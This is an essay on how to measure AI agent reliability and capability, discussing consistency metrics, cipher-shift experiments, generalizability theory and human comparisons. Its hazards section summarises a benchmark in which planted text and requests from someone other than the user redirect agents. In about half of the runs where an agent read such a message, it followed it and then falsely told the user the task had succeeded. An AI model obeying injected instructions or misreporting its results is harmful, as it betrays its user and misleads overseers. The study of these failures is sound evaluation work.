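An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for instance by searching the web or changing a booking, so it has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research and reasoning tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 τ-bench tasks in which an earlier study had found errors.

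Accuracy rose considerably over the period, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newest models were only modestly better at handling reworded instructions.

The overall score, however, measures more than stability as this report defines it. It also covers how well an agent predicts its own success, whether it takes the same steps each time, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent loses points if it reaches the right answer by different steps on every run. Consistent success or failure across repeated runs counts for one-ninth of the score, and stability under reworded instructions for another ninth.

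The measure of consistent outcomes is more relevant here. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the agent's consistency on it is

(2p − 1)².

An agent scores 1 on this measure if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. A single exception lowers the score to 0.36, and a three-to-two split lowers it to 0.04. All the models had low consistency scores, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

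Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. A simpler explanation is the consistency formula, which gives the highest score to a small model that fails a task every time and a score close to zero to a better model that succeeds half the time. As models improve on a hard task, their consistency should therefore fall before it rises.

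The results on GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, are compatible with this. As the tasks got harder, consistency tended to rise steadily for some models and fall steadily for others. We would expect it to rise for a weak model that goes from occasional success to certain failure, and to fall for a strong model that goes from certain success to occasional success. Comparing a larger and a smaller model only on tasks that both can usually solve would better test whether size reduces stability.

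### The same task with hazards added

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, compare each task with a simpler twin. The agent works in a simulated set of nine apps, and the twin contains nothing designed to get in its way. The other versions have the same instruction and the same correct outcome, but the researchers add one or more of four hazards:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. In one case, the user has chosen a new password and a contact named Michael emails to suggest a different one.
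- A record contains planted text that tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task does not involve.
- An app returns an error without making clear whether the agent's last action took effect, so repeating it might, for example, send a payment twice.

They tested 16 models on 618 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that six of the models completed.

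| Model | No hazards | Someone else's request | Unclear error | All four hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 45.6% | 96.2% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 32.8% | 79.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 24.9% | 76.7% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 66.7% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| GLM-5 | 65.6% | 40.1% | 45.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0% | 32.2% | 28.9% | 18.9% |

Across all 16 models, the average score fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all four hazards were present. Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models lost the most points. The five with the best scores on the twins lost an average of 46.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the five with the worst. But the weaker models started with lower scores. As a share of their original successes, the top five lost 50% and the bottom five 56%, so the stronger models were, if anything, slightly more stable.

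The type of hazard matters more than this overall comparison suggests. Stronger models coped better with unclear errors, which barely affected Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. But the stronger models lost a larger share of their successes when the hazard was a request from another person. One reason is that stronger agents read more of the messages in which the hazards appear. An agent that never opens Michael's email cannot follow his suggestion, so a weak model can seem stable because it missed the hazard.

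Lia and Dipta also separate lost capability from lost reliability, using the 13 models that attempted every task four times. They count a task as lost capability if the model solved it before but now fails all four attempts, and as lost reliability if it now succeeds on some attempts but not all. All 13 models lost more capability than reliability.

Hazards made GPT-5.6 Sol less consistent and also more likely to fail a task on every attempt. The share of tasks it solved on some attempts but not others rose from 9% without hazards to 27% with all four. The share it failed on every attempt rose much more, from at most 8% to 56%. Letting it try again would therefore recover only part of the loss. With all four hazards, it solved 44% of tasks at least once in four tries, compared with a 92.5% success rate on a single try without hazards.

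"Lost capability" may be a misleading name for many of these failures. An agent that sets Michael's password can change a password. Its mistake was in deciding whose instructions to follow, which the twin did not require it to do. In about half of the runs in which an agent read such a message, it followed the instructions in the message and then told the user that the task had succeeded. Failing in the same way four times suggests a settled tendency to accept such requests, which making the agent more consistent would not correct.

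A model's score without these hazards is also a poor guide to how well it handles them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra scored less than two points apart on the hazard-free twins but 45 points apart with all four hazards. Each model ran only once per task, but chance cannot explain a 45-point gap across 618 tasks.

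## What counts as a close variant of a task?

An agent that can set a password may set the wrong one after reading an email. This counts as instability only if the task with the email is a close variant of the task without it. People judge closeness by at least five standards: similar text, the same meaning, the same solution method, the same difficulty for people, and similar frequency in the model's training data.

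These standards often give different results. The table applies them to three changes to the jam problem and two changes to other tasks. One is sorting numbers in descending instead of ascending order. The other involves a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "jam" into "wnz", and a shift of 2 turns it into "lco".

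| Change | Similar text? | Same meaning? | Same method? | Equally hard for people? | Equally common in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam problem, new wording | Partly | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Probably |
| Jam problem, "all but" | Yes | No | No | Debatable | Probably not |
| Jam problem, 4,387 boxes of 692 jars | Yes | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Sorting numbers, descending order | Yes | No | Nearly | Probably | Roughly |
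| Decoding a cipher, shift of 2 instead of 13 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | No |

Several entries are guesses, but no two columns match.

The strictest of the five standards requires a variant to have the same meaning as the original task. Only the reworded variant meets it, so variants with new numbers don't count. This standard suits tests of prompt sensitivity, but testing whether a model has learned a method requires variants with different answers.

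Researchers can measure how hard a variant is for people by testing people, as Gardner and colleagues did for their contrast sets. But a change that makes no difference to people can matter to a model. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) had five models count the words in lists of up to 100 words. A person would find 29 words about as easy to count as 30, but the models were often more accurate on multiples of ten. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in ordinary text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). A model that tends to answer with round numbers would also be right more often on lists of 30, so this result doesn't show that the models were better at counting those lists.

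### Nearly the same text, a different method

Similar text is the easiest standard to apply, because software can measure it. It can be a poor guide to whether two problems need the same method. For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues turned each problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content. For each edited problem, they ranked all 279 originals by similarity and noted the rank r of the problem's own original. They then calculated

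mean reciprocal rank = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r₂₇₉) / 279.

The score is 1 if every edited problem's own original ranks first in similarity, and an original in second place counts as a half. The simple edits scored 0.995 and the hard edits 0.986. So at most about three of the simple edits and eight of the hard ones were closer to another problem than to their own original, even though only the simple edits keep the original method.

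High scores on this measure do not mean that the texts are nearly identical, because an edited problem only has to resemble its original more than it resembles 278 other problems. For an edited problem about people at a round table, most of those other problems are about something else.

The method of solution distinguishes the two kinds of edit, but someone has to decide what the method is. Most of Huang and colleagues' simple edits changed numbers. Others replaced the quantity to be found with a related one, or a mathematical concept with a contrasting one. The PhD students who wrote the edits judged that the method had stayed the same.

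It is debatable whether the hard version of the round-table problem is a close variant of the original. It adds the condition that the second of the three presenters sits in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases in which they sit together. The original answer of 1/12 therefore becomes 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Solved this way, the hard version needs the original method and one extra step.

Li, Yuan and Xu propose a more systematic way to group items. They label each item with the information available to the model, the type of task, the operations that solve it, and the required form of the answer. Items that share all four labels form a "capability slice". They traced one model's weakness at competition mathematics to particular combinations of operations, such as tracking constraints while handling boundary cases. The model did worse on some combinations than its results on pairs of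 operations predicted. A model can therefore perform very differently on two problems that share most of their operations.

These labels describe the items, not what a model was trained on. Decoding with a shift of 13 and decoding with a shift of 2 would probably get the same four labels, even if a model had been trained more on one than the other.

### Thirteen places or two

To a programmer, the two shifts are the same task, because one short program can do both if you change a number. A shift of 13 is far more common on the web, since people in online forums use it to hide puzzle answers. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also fairly common, as a shift of 1 is the simplest example of a cipher and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3.

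In the first version of *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 shift ciphers, using 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. The prompt stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, 51% with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with the other shifts.

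They compared common and rare versions of other tasks too. The table shows GPT-4's results, with frequencies estimated from large collections of web text.

| Common version | Rarer version | How many times more common | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode with a shift of 13 | Decode with a shift of 2 | About 60 | 51% | 2% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | About 150 | 80% | 32% |
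| Pig Latin that adds "-way" to words starting with a vowel | Pig Latin that adds "-hay" | About 9 | 42% | 23% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | Sort them in ascending order | About 1.5 | 80% | 82% |

The last row shows that GPT-4's trouble with reverse alphabetical order does not come from a general difficulty with reversing a sort. Reversing the order made little difference for numbers, where both orders are common, but a large difference for words.

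Extra complexity does not explain the cipher results either. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, treat a cipher as more complex if decoding it takes more steps. By that measure, a shift of 2 should be harder than a shift of 1 and easier than a shift of 3, and GPT-4 did well on shifts of 1 and 3.

GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent English. It decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". For one sentence with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's most famous speech. McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

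P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

Only one answer fits a given cipher text, so the first factor on the right should be enough to identify it. But a model trained on few examples of a particular shift can estimate that factor only roughly, so the second factor, how common the answer is as a piece of text, has more influence. The claim is only that models' errors look as if the models carried out this calculation, not that they do.

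The rule also predicts that unusual sentences will be harder to decode than ordinary ones, even with a familiar shift. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on sentences with odd, shuffled words. Two messages in the same cipher may therefore not be close variants if closeness is judged by frequency.

Later models did better on the rare versions. McCoy and colleagues found that Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, although it was still most accurate at a shift of 13. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) then tested o1-preview, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. The model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including ciphers with shifts of 13 (common) and 12 (rare).

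Those scores were close to the maximum, which could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the encoded sentences were unusual, it decoded them better with a shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12. It also generated much more text while working on the shift of 12, even where its accuracy was the same. For acronyms, it was right 100% of the time with the words' first letters and 99.9% with their second letters, but it generated far more text for the second letters. On the other three tasks, the amount of text was almost equal.

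These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they do not show that today's leading models have trouble with rare shifts. A model that can run a short program should have little trouble with them. In Queen and Zou's re-tests, a similar weakness with unusual number bases had largely disappeared by 2026.

### A narrow capability or a distant variant?

Suppose someone had claimed in 2023 that GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers. Its score of 2% with a shift of 2 seems to refute the claim, because the method is the same for every shift, and the prompt stated the shift and gave an example. Claude 3's success on some rare shifts suggests that a language model can learn a more general method. If we excused GPT-4's failure because a shift of 2 is rare on the web, we could excuse any failure by calling the failed item too far from the training data.

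A close variant is supposed to show whether a skill survives a change that shouldn't matter. But changing a cipher's shift from 13 to 2 left GPT-4 with much less relevant training data. Its results on each shift may be quite steady, so "unstable" seems the wrong word for a model that decodes one fairly well and the other hardly ever.

Fast typists can be hopeless on a keyboard with the letters rearranged, even though the task of finding and pressing each letter is the same. We wouldn't call their typing unstable, but we also wouldn't say that they can type quickly on any keyboard. Similarly, GPT-4's failures on rare shifts are not evidence that it was unreliable at common ones. But they do refute the claim that it could decode shift ciphers in general, even though the rarity of a shift of 2 explains why it failed there.

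This leaves open whether the model lacked a general method or did not use it. McCoy and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy on ciphers considerably, although common shifts stayed easier. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better instructions, which helped older models most on the less common shifts. The instructions may have worked by explaining what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. Shifts of 10 were an exception, where Llama 3.1 405B improved but GPT-4o got worse. If a few lines of advice can restore much of the accuracy, the model already had at least part of the method, which is a reason to state the test conditions when claiming a capability. McCoy and colleagues conclude only that rare versions are harder for language models, not that they are impossible.

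They also did not test people. They expect people to do about equally well on all shifts, because people can hold a rule in mind and apply it deliberately, but they note that people, too, do better on tasks they have practised.

### What is outside the training data?

Knowing which variants are outside a model's training data would help, but that data is usually secret. McCoy and colleagues instead counted cipher shifts in C4, a public collection of web text. Their results suggest that C4 is an imperfect substitute. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents, since forum posts mostly use a shift of 13 and tutorials on ciphers mostly use 1 or 3. A model may also learn more from a tutorial that prints a message beside its coded form than from a forum post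 with only the coded form.

If a model's training data were public, researchers wouldn't have to guess what was in it. McCoy and colleagues tried one such model, OLMo, but it scored zero on most of their tasks, so there was no pattern to compare with the data.

Even with complete access to the training data, researchers would still have to decide what counts as "outside" it. For example, the exact string of letters in a news sentence encoded with a shift of 13 has probably never appeared anywhere, but "gur", the coded form of "the", appears in many forum posts, and so does the task itself. Nearly every new item is outside a vast collection of text if items are compared as whole strings, but almost none are if they are compared by topic. Choosing a level of description between these extremes requires deciding what makes two tasks the same.

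Counting at the chosen level is also difficult. To compare how common the two ways of sorting words are, McCoy and colleagues counted mentions of each in C4 and found 95,942 for alphabetical order and 629 for reverse alphabetical order. But a text can contain a sorted list without naming its order, and they suspect this happens more with ascending numbers than with descending ones.

Web text is also only part of a model's training. After learning to predict text, a model usually learns from examples of good answers or from rewards, and its developer can generate as many practice ciphers as it likes for this later training. McCoy and colleagues studied only the effects of the text-prediction stage.

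We might try to infer from a model's behaviour what it saw in training. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift of the alphabet had produced them. Every shift was equally likely, so the models' probabilities reflected their own preferences. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because of Caesar's cipher. Llama 3.2 spread its guesses more widely and favoured larger shifts more than the Gemma models did. All three were presumably trained on a great deal of web text, yet their patterns differed, so counting how often each shift appears on the web cannot establish which shifts are familiar to every model. The experiment also did not measure skill in decoding a shift, which is different from a preference for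 guessing it.

It would also be circular to infer from a model's failure on a shift that the shift was rare in training, and then use that rarity to explain the failure.

### Radicals and incidentals

Designers of tests for people had a similar problem when they began to generate questions from templates, because they needed to know which changes would make a question harder. *Item Generation for Test Development*, edited by Irvine and Kyllonen (2002), is the usual reference for the distinction between radicals and incidentals. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) defines radicals as the features that designers expect to affect difficulty, and incidentals as surface features that they assume do not. In the jam problem, the number of steps is a radical and Mia's name is an incidental.

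Designers can check these assumptions against results. In *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty* (2019), Chen, Zilles and colleagues analysed students' answers to questions from more than 300 templates in four university science and engineering courses. For most templates, the choice of values had no significant effect on difficulty. The features that did affect difficulty tended to have fewer than ten possible values, and changing them sometimes changed the set-up of the problem, for instance from an upward force to a downward one. After seeing the results for a template, Chen and colleagues could usually tell why some versions were harder.

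This lets researchers measure closeness instead of relying on opinion, but they still have to decide whose results to use. The size of a shift is probably an incidental for people, but it was a radical for GPT-4. If we call every feature that affects a model's score a radical, then by definition no surface change can lower that score. Using people's results avoids this problem because they don't depend on the model being tested. But it assumes that a change that is harmless to people should also be harmless to a model, which is a decision about what we want from models.

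### Naming the conditions in advance

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory. In this theory, the tester has to name the set of conditions a score should represent, such as all the questions, occasions and markers that would have been acceptable, before asking how reliable the score is. Cronbach's group called a person's average over that whole set the universe score. A test result estimates the universe score, and the same result can be a good estimate for one set of conditions and a bad one for another.

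GPT-4's results on ciphers show how much depends on the choice.

| Shifts that the score should cover | GPT-4's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13 only | 51% |
| 1, 3 and 13 | 70% |
| All 25, weighted equally | Between 8% and 11% |

These averages are all valid, but they measure different things. Weighting the 25 shifts by how often people use them would give a higher figure than weighting them equally, and that figure might be more useful to someone who wants to decode old forum posts.

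The theory can also show how many conditions to test. Suppose we want to compare models across all 25 shifts but test only n of them, chosen at random. In its simplest form, the reliability of the comparison is

V(models) / [V(models) + V(models × shifts) / n].

V(models) is the variance between the models' averages over all the shifts. V(models × shifts) is the variance from different models doing well on different shifts, plus random error. If these are 0.02 and 0.06, testing one shift gives a reliability of 0.25, three gives 0.5, and twelve gives 0.8. The formula assumes that the shifts are a random sample, so it does not apply if we test only the most familiar ones, 1, 3 and 13. If the claim is only about a shift of 13, the other shifts don't matter and we only need to test enough sentences with that shift.

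Jo and Wilson propose something similar for AI research, an "evaluation card" on which researchers state what a higher score is meant to show, which sources of variation they averaged over, and which they held fixed. In Jo and Wilson's own experiments, for instance, they averaged over rewordings but kept the sampling settings the same and did not put a long conversation before the question.

Naming the conditions prevents a researcher from deciding after a failure that the failed variant was never part of the task. But the theory cannot determine which conditions to name or how much weight to give each, so a programmer and a forum reader could both apply it correctly and reach opposite conclusions about GPT-4.

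### Measuring distance from experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much knowledge was built into the system and how much practice it had. With unlimited training data, a developer can get a high score on almost any fixed task. He proposed judging a system by how efficiently it turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that differ from its past ones.

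He measures the gap between old and new tasks with the lengths of computer programs. In simplified form,

generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S).

S is the shortest program that solves the new task, and T is the shortest one that does best on the training examples. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when T is available. The ratio H(S | T) / H(S) is near 0 if the training solution supplies almost everything needed to produce S, and near 1 if it supplies almost nothing.

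For a system with plenty of practice at a shift of 13, T could be "move each letter back 13 places". Adapting T to a shift of 2 only requires changing the number, so the generalization difficulty is close to 0. By this measure, the two shifts are close even for a system that has never seen a shift of 2, and failing on it is a failure to generalize. The measure uses T, the shortest program that fits the system's experience, which may differ from what the system learned. A model that had stored 13 pairs of letters, such as "a" and "n", would also decode a shift of 13 perfectly, but those pairs wouldn't help it decode a shift of 2.

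Chollet's proposal therefore distinguishes how much practice a system has had from how much that practice could have taught it, which the standard of frequency does not do. However, no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, and for short programs the result depends on the programming language. The calculation also needs a full account of the system's experience.

As a practical substitute, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. He kept some of the puzzles secret so that nobody could train on them. A developer can still write thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on those, and someone then has to judge whether they are too similar to the secret ones.

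## How reliably must a model succeed before we say it has the capability?

After choosing which variants belong to a task, we must decide how many of them a model has to solve. If we required success on every variant, we would have to deny that people can add, because people make occasional mistakes. But one success is too few, because a program that outputs random words will occasionally produce a right answer.

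Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, base their answer on the philosophy of human ability. On their account, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model "tries" to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They don't assume that models have intentions.

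### Trying, reliability and background conditions

A model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a suitable range of questions whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt, any worked examples, the method of choosing each word and any filter on the output. Harding and Sharadin compare them to the lighting in a room where someone has to tell antique vases from forgeries, since bad light may cause mistakes without reducing the person's expertise.

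Their test for trying has two parts. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt had told the model to answer 57 to every question, the answer would still be right, but it would not be evidence of addition because it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24. A model whose totals are always one too high can also pass the test, so it counts as trying to add even though its answers are wrong.

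Harding and Sharadin set no percentage for "reliably". More reliable success is stronger evidence of a capability, but the evidence is weaker if the model attempts only a narrow range of questions. A tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards the answers that were not attempts. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

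Suppose a model receives the jam problem with 100 different sets of numbers. It gets 97 right when the problem is a list ("boxes: 4; jars per box: 6; jars sold: 9; jars left: ?") and 35 right when it is a story about Mia. Its answers to the lists change with the numbers but stay the same when the jars become tins, so it counts as trying to solve the problem. The model therefore has the capability to work out how many jars are left, despite its failures on the stories, because success under one suitable set of conditions is enough.

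That verdict treats the format as a background condition. We could instead treat the change from list to story as irrelevant, like replacing the plus sign with "plus". Many of the model's right answers to the lists would then fail the test for trying, because they would change when the list became a story, and discarding them would leave much less evidence of the capability. Harding and Sharadin's definitions allow both treatments, since a new prompt template and an irrelevant change both alter the text but not the question.

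A tester might also say that reading the story is part of the task, which would be reasonable if the claim is that the model can solve word problems. Harding and Sharadin require testers to decide beforehand which questions represent the capability and what counts as success, but they think the right choice depends on where people will use the model. So we cannot use their account to decide whether this model has the capability until someone has chosen a standard of closeness.

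The account does rule out some conditions that make success too easy. If the prompt contains the answer, a model can succeed by copying it. Changing the numbers in the problem but not the supplied answer would expose the copying, because the model's output would stay the same.

### Missing skills and blocked skills

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben has the general ability to swim but not the specific ability to swim now. Philosophers call the ropes a mask, meaning a condition that blocks an ability without removing it. Harding and Sharadin give an AI example, a filter that stops every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, but the product that combines the model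 and the filter can't produce it.

When a model fails a variant, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be blocked by something about the variant. One failure is weak evidence for either reading. Jo and Wilson describe a family of statistical models from educational testing in which someone with a skill has a small chance of slipping and someone without it has a small chance of guessing right. Suppose the chance of a slip is 10%, the chance of a lucky guess is 20%, and we start by assuming that a model is equally likely to have the skill or lack it. After one right answer and one wrong one, the chance that it has the skill is 36%. After three right answers and one wrong one, it is 92%.

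This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which Jo and Wilson think is more reasonable for people than for AI systems. If stories prevent our model from doing arithmetic, we learn little more from ten failures on stories than from one, so other kinds of test are more useful.

| Further test | Result that suggests a blocked skill | Result that suggests a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
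| A better prompt | The model succeeds on new variants as well | It succeeds only if the prompt supplies the method |
| More attempts | Some right answers that guessing can't explain | No right answers in a large number of attempts |
| Brief training | A little training on other items restores success | The model needs about as much training as one starting from nothing |

Better prompts often reduce the failures on altered tasks. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models were almost perfect on the original puzzles and much worse on the altered ones. Prompts that asked for structured thinking reliably improved the results but did not close the gap. The improvement suggests that the models already had a skill but something kept them from using it. The remaining failures are harder to interpret because an even better prompt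 might have fixed them.

Removing a difficulty that may be hiding one skill can also reveal that the model lacks another. In *EngiBench* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, models averaged 81.5% on problems with small changes to the wording or numbers. When the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract mathematics, the average rose to 89.4%. The models could evidently do the mathematics in many of the problems they had failed, but they may have lacked the skill of turning a description into mathematics, which is a large part of an engineer's job.

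Repeated attempts can show that a success rate is low, but not that it is zero. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a model counts as incapable of a problem if it fails all of 128 attempts, which means that its true success rate is probably below 2.3%. It counts as capable if it succeeds at least one time in eight. They also show how complete failure can hide partial skill. If a problem has five steps and a model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, its chance of solving the whole problem is

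0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

A model like this would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. If training raised its success rate on each step to 70%, it would solve the whole problem 17% of the time and count as capable. Testing the steps separately would have revealed its partial skill before training.

Wang and colleagues trained models on single steps in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. They regard the ability to solve the longer problems as new. Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, regard success after very little training as indirect evidence that a model already had an ability. Both descriptions fit a model that goes from 30% to 70% on each step, because it could already do each step some of the time but could almost never complete five in a row.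 We therefore need to specify whether we mean the steps or the combination before we can use brief training to judge whether a skill was missing.

A mask that prevents trying is a problem for the conditional account. Kittle retells a famous objection about Larry, whose pathological aversion to red sweets makes him unable even to try to take one. He would succeed if he tried, so the account implies he can take one, although it seems that he can't. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a similar difficulty with a model trained so perfectly to refuse that no prompt makes it try to write hate speech. One repair they mention is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. For a text-only model, they measure availability by how likely the model is to perform the action.

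### People fail variants too

People often fail variants of problems they can solve, so failing a variant does not by itself show that a model lacks the skill. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right choice is A and 7, but most people leave out the 7. Many more people choose correctly when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults, although the logic is the same.

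Puzzles with identical moves can also differ greatly in difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) describes disguised versions in which monsters exchange globes or change the globes' sizes. People took up to 16 times as long on the hardest version as on the easiest. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute this to the load on working memory. To change a globe's size, for instance, a player must imagine the new size before comparing it with another globe's.

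People made no net progress for most of the time they spent on the puzzle, then finished quickly, at about the same speed in every version. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people who could manipulate one of the disguised puzzles directly solved it in half the time of people using pencil and paper. We would expect this if the disguise had blocked a skill they already had. These differences are in speed rather than accuracy, but a strict time limit would have made the slower solutions look like failures.

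Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people and 46 language models on short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose "colder". When the scenario had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% did. In the main test, 142 people averaged 71% correct, and the models tended to do worse on the same kinds of scenario as people did. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored higher than people, at 90% and 87%.

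A second group of people saw some of the questions twice and tended to repeat their mistakes, which weakens Jo and Wilson's contrast between random human errors and systematic AI errors. But the stew result may not be a failure of reasoning. Guessing would give 50%, so a score below 1% means that nearly everyone understood the question in the same way, probably assuming that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew.

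People can also be very stable. Human experts in EngiBench scored 8.73 on the original problems and 8.74 on the altered ones. So we need to test people on the same variants as the models, which most of the studies of language models described above did not do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence.

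A fair comparison between people and machines must also allow for differences in how they receive a task and give their answers. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws this point from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so dropping toys may show only poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts could be the reason, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that the ability itself was missing.

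Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Webb and colleagues did something like the third when they let GPT-4 use code to find letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. A performance gap that remains under fair conditions is better evidence of a difference in ability. But as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it shows that the model lacks the ability altogether only if abilities are all-or-nothing.

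### Do machines fail in a different way?

Many benchmarks use exams written for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a few questions are enough to find the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions that rules out every human misunderstanding a keystone set. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let F be the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S satisfies the condition

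if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model's interpretation of a concept may lie outside F, in which case the model could answer every question in S correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding and say that it involves combinations of right and wrong answers that no human would give.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example that met given constraints, 40% of the time at editing one, and about 27% of the time at judging whether an example fitted the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly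 explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison. The post also halves all the published failure rates, because Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled some of them so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100%. In this experiment, however, they doubled only the rate for judging examples, reported as 55%, so the two 40% figures should not be halved.

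The objection about people has some experimental support. Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work in which people who could say how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often judged 798 to be odd. This doesn't show that people fail as often as the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. To show that the models' errors differ in kind from people's, they would need to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

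Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge examples they had produced themselves. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%, so not all language models are this inconsistent. But on a broader test, in which models graded their own answers to related questions, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with mismatches in 33% of cases compared with 23%.

The argument about exams depends only on models being able to pass in ways that people rarely can, not on these rates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's word-for-word recall of MATH-500 problems is good evidence that they can. So a tester who wants to know whether a model can apply a concept should test that directly rather than infer it from a good definition.

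### One success or success every time

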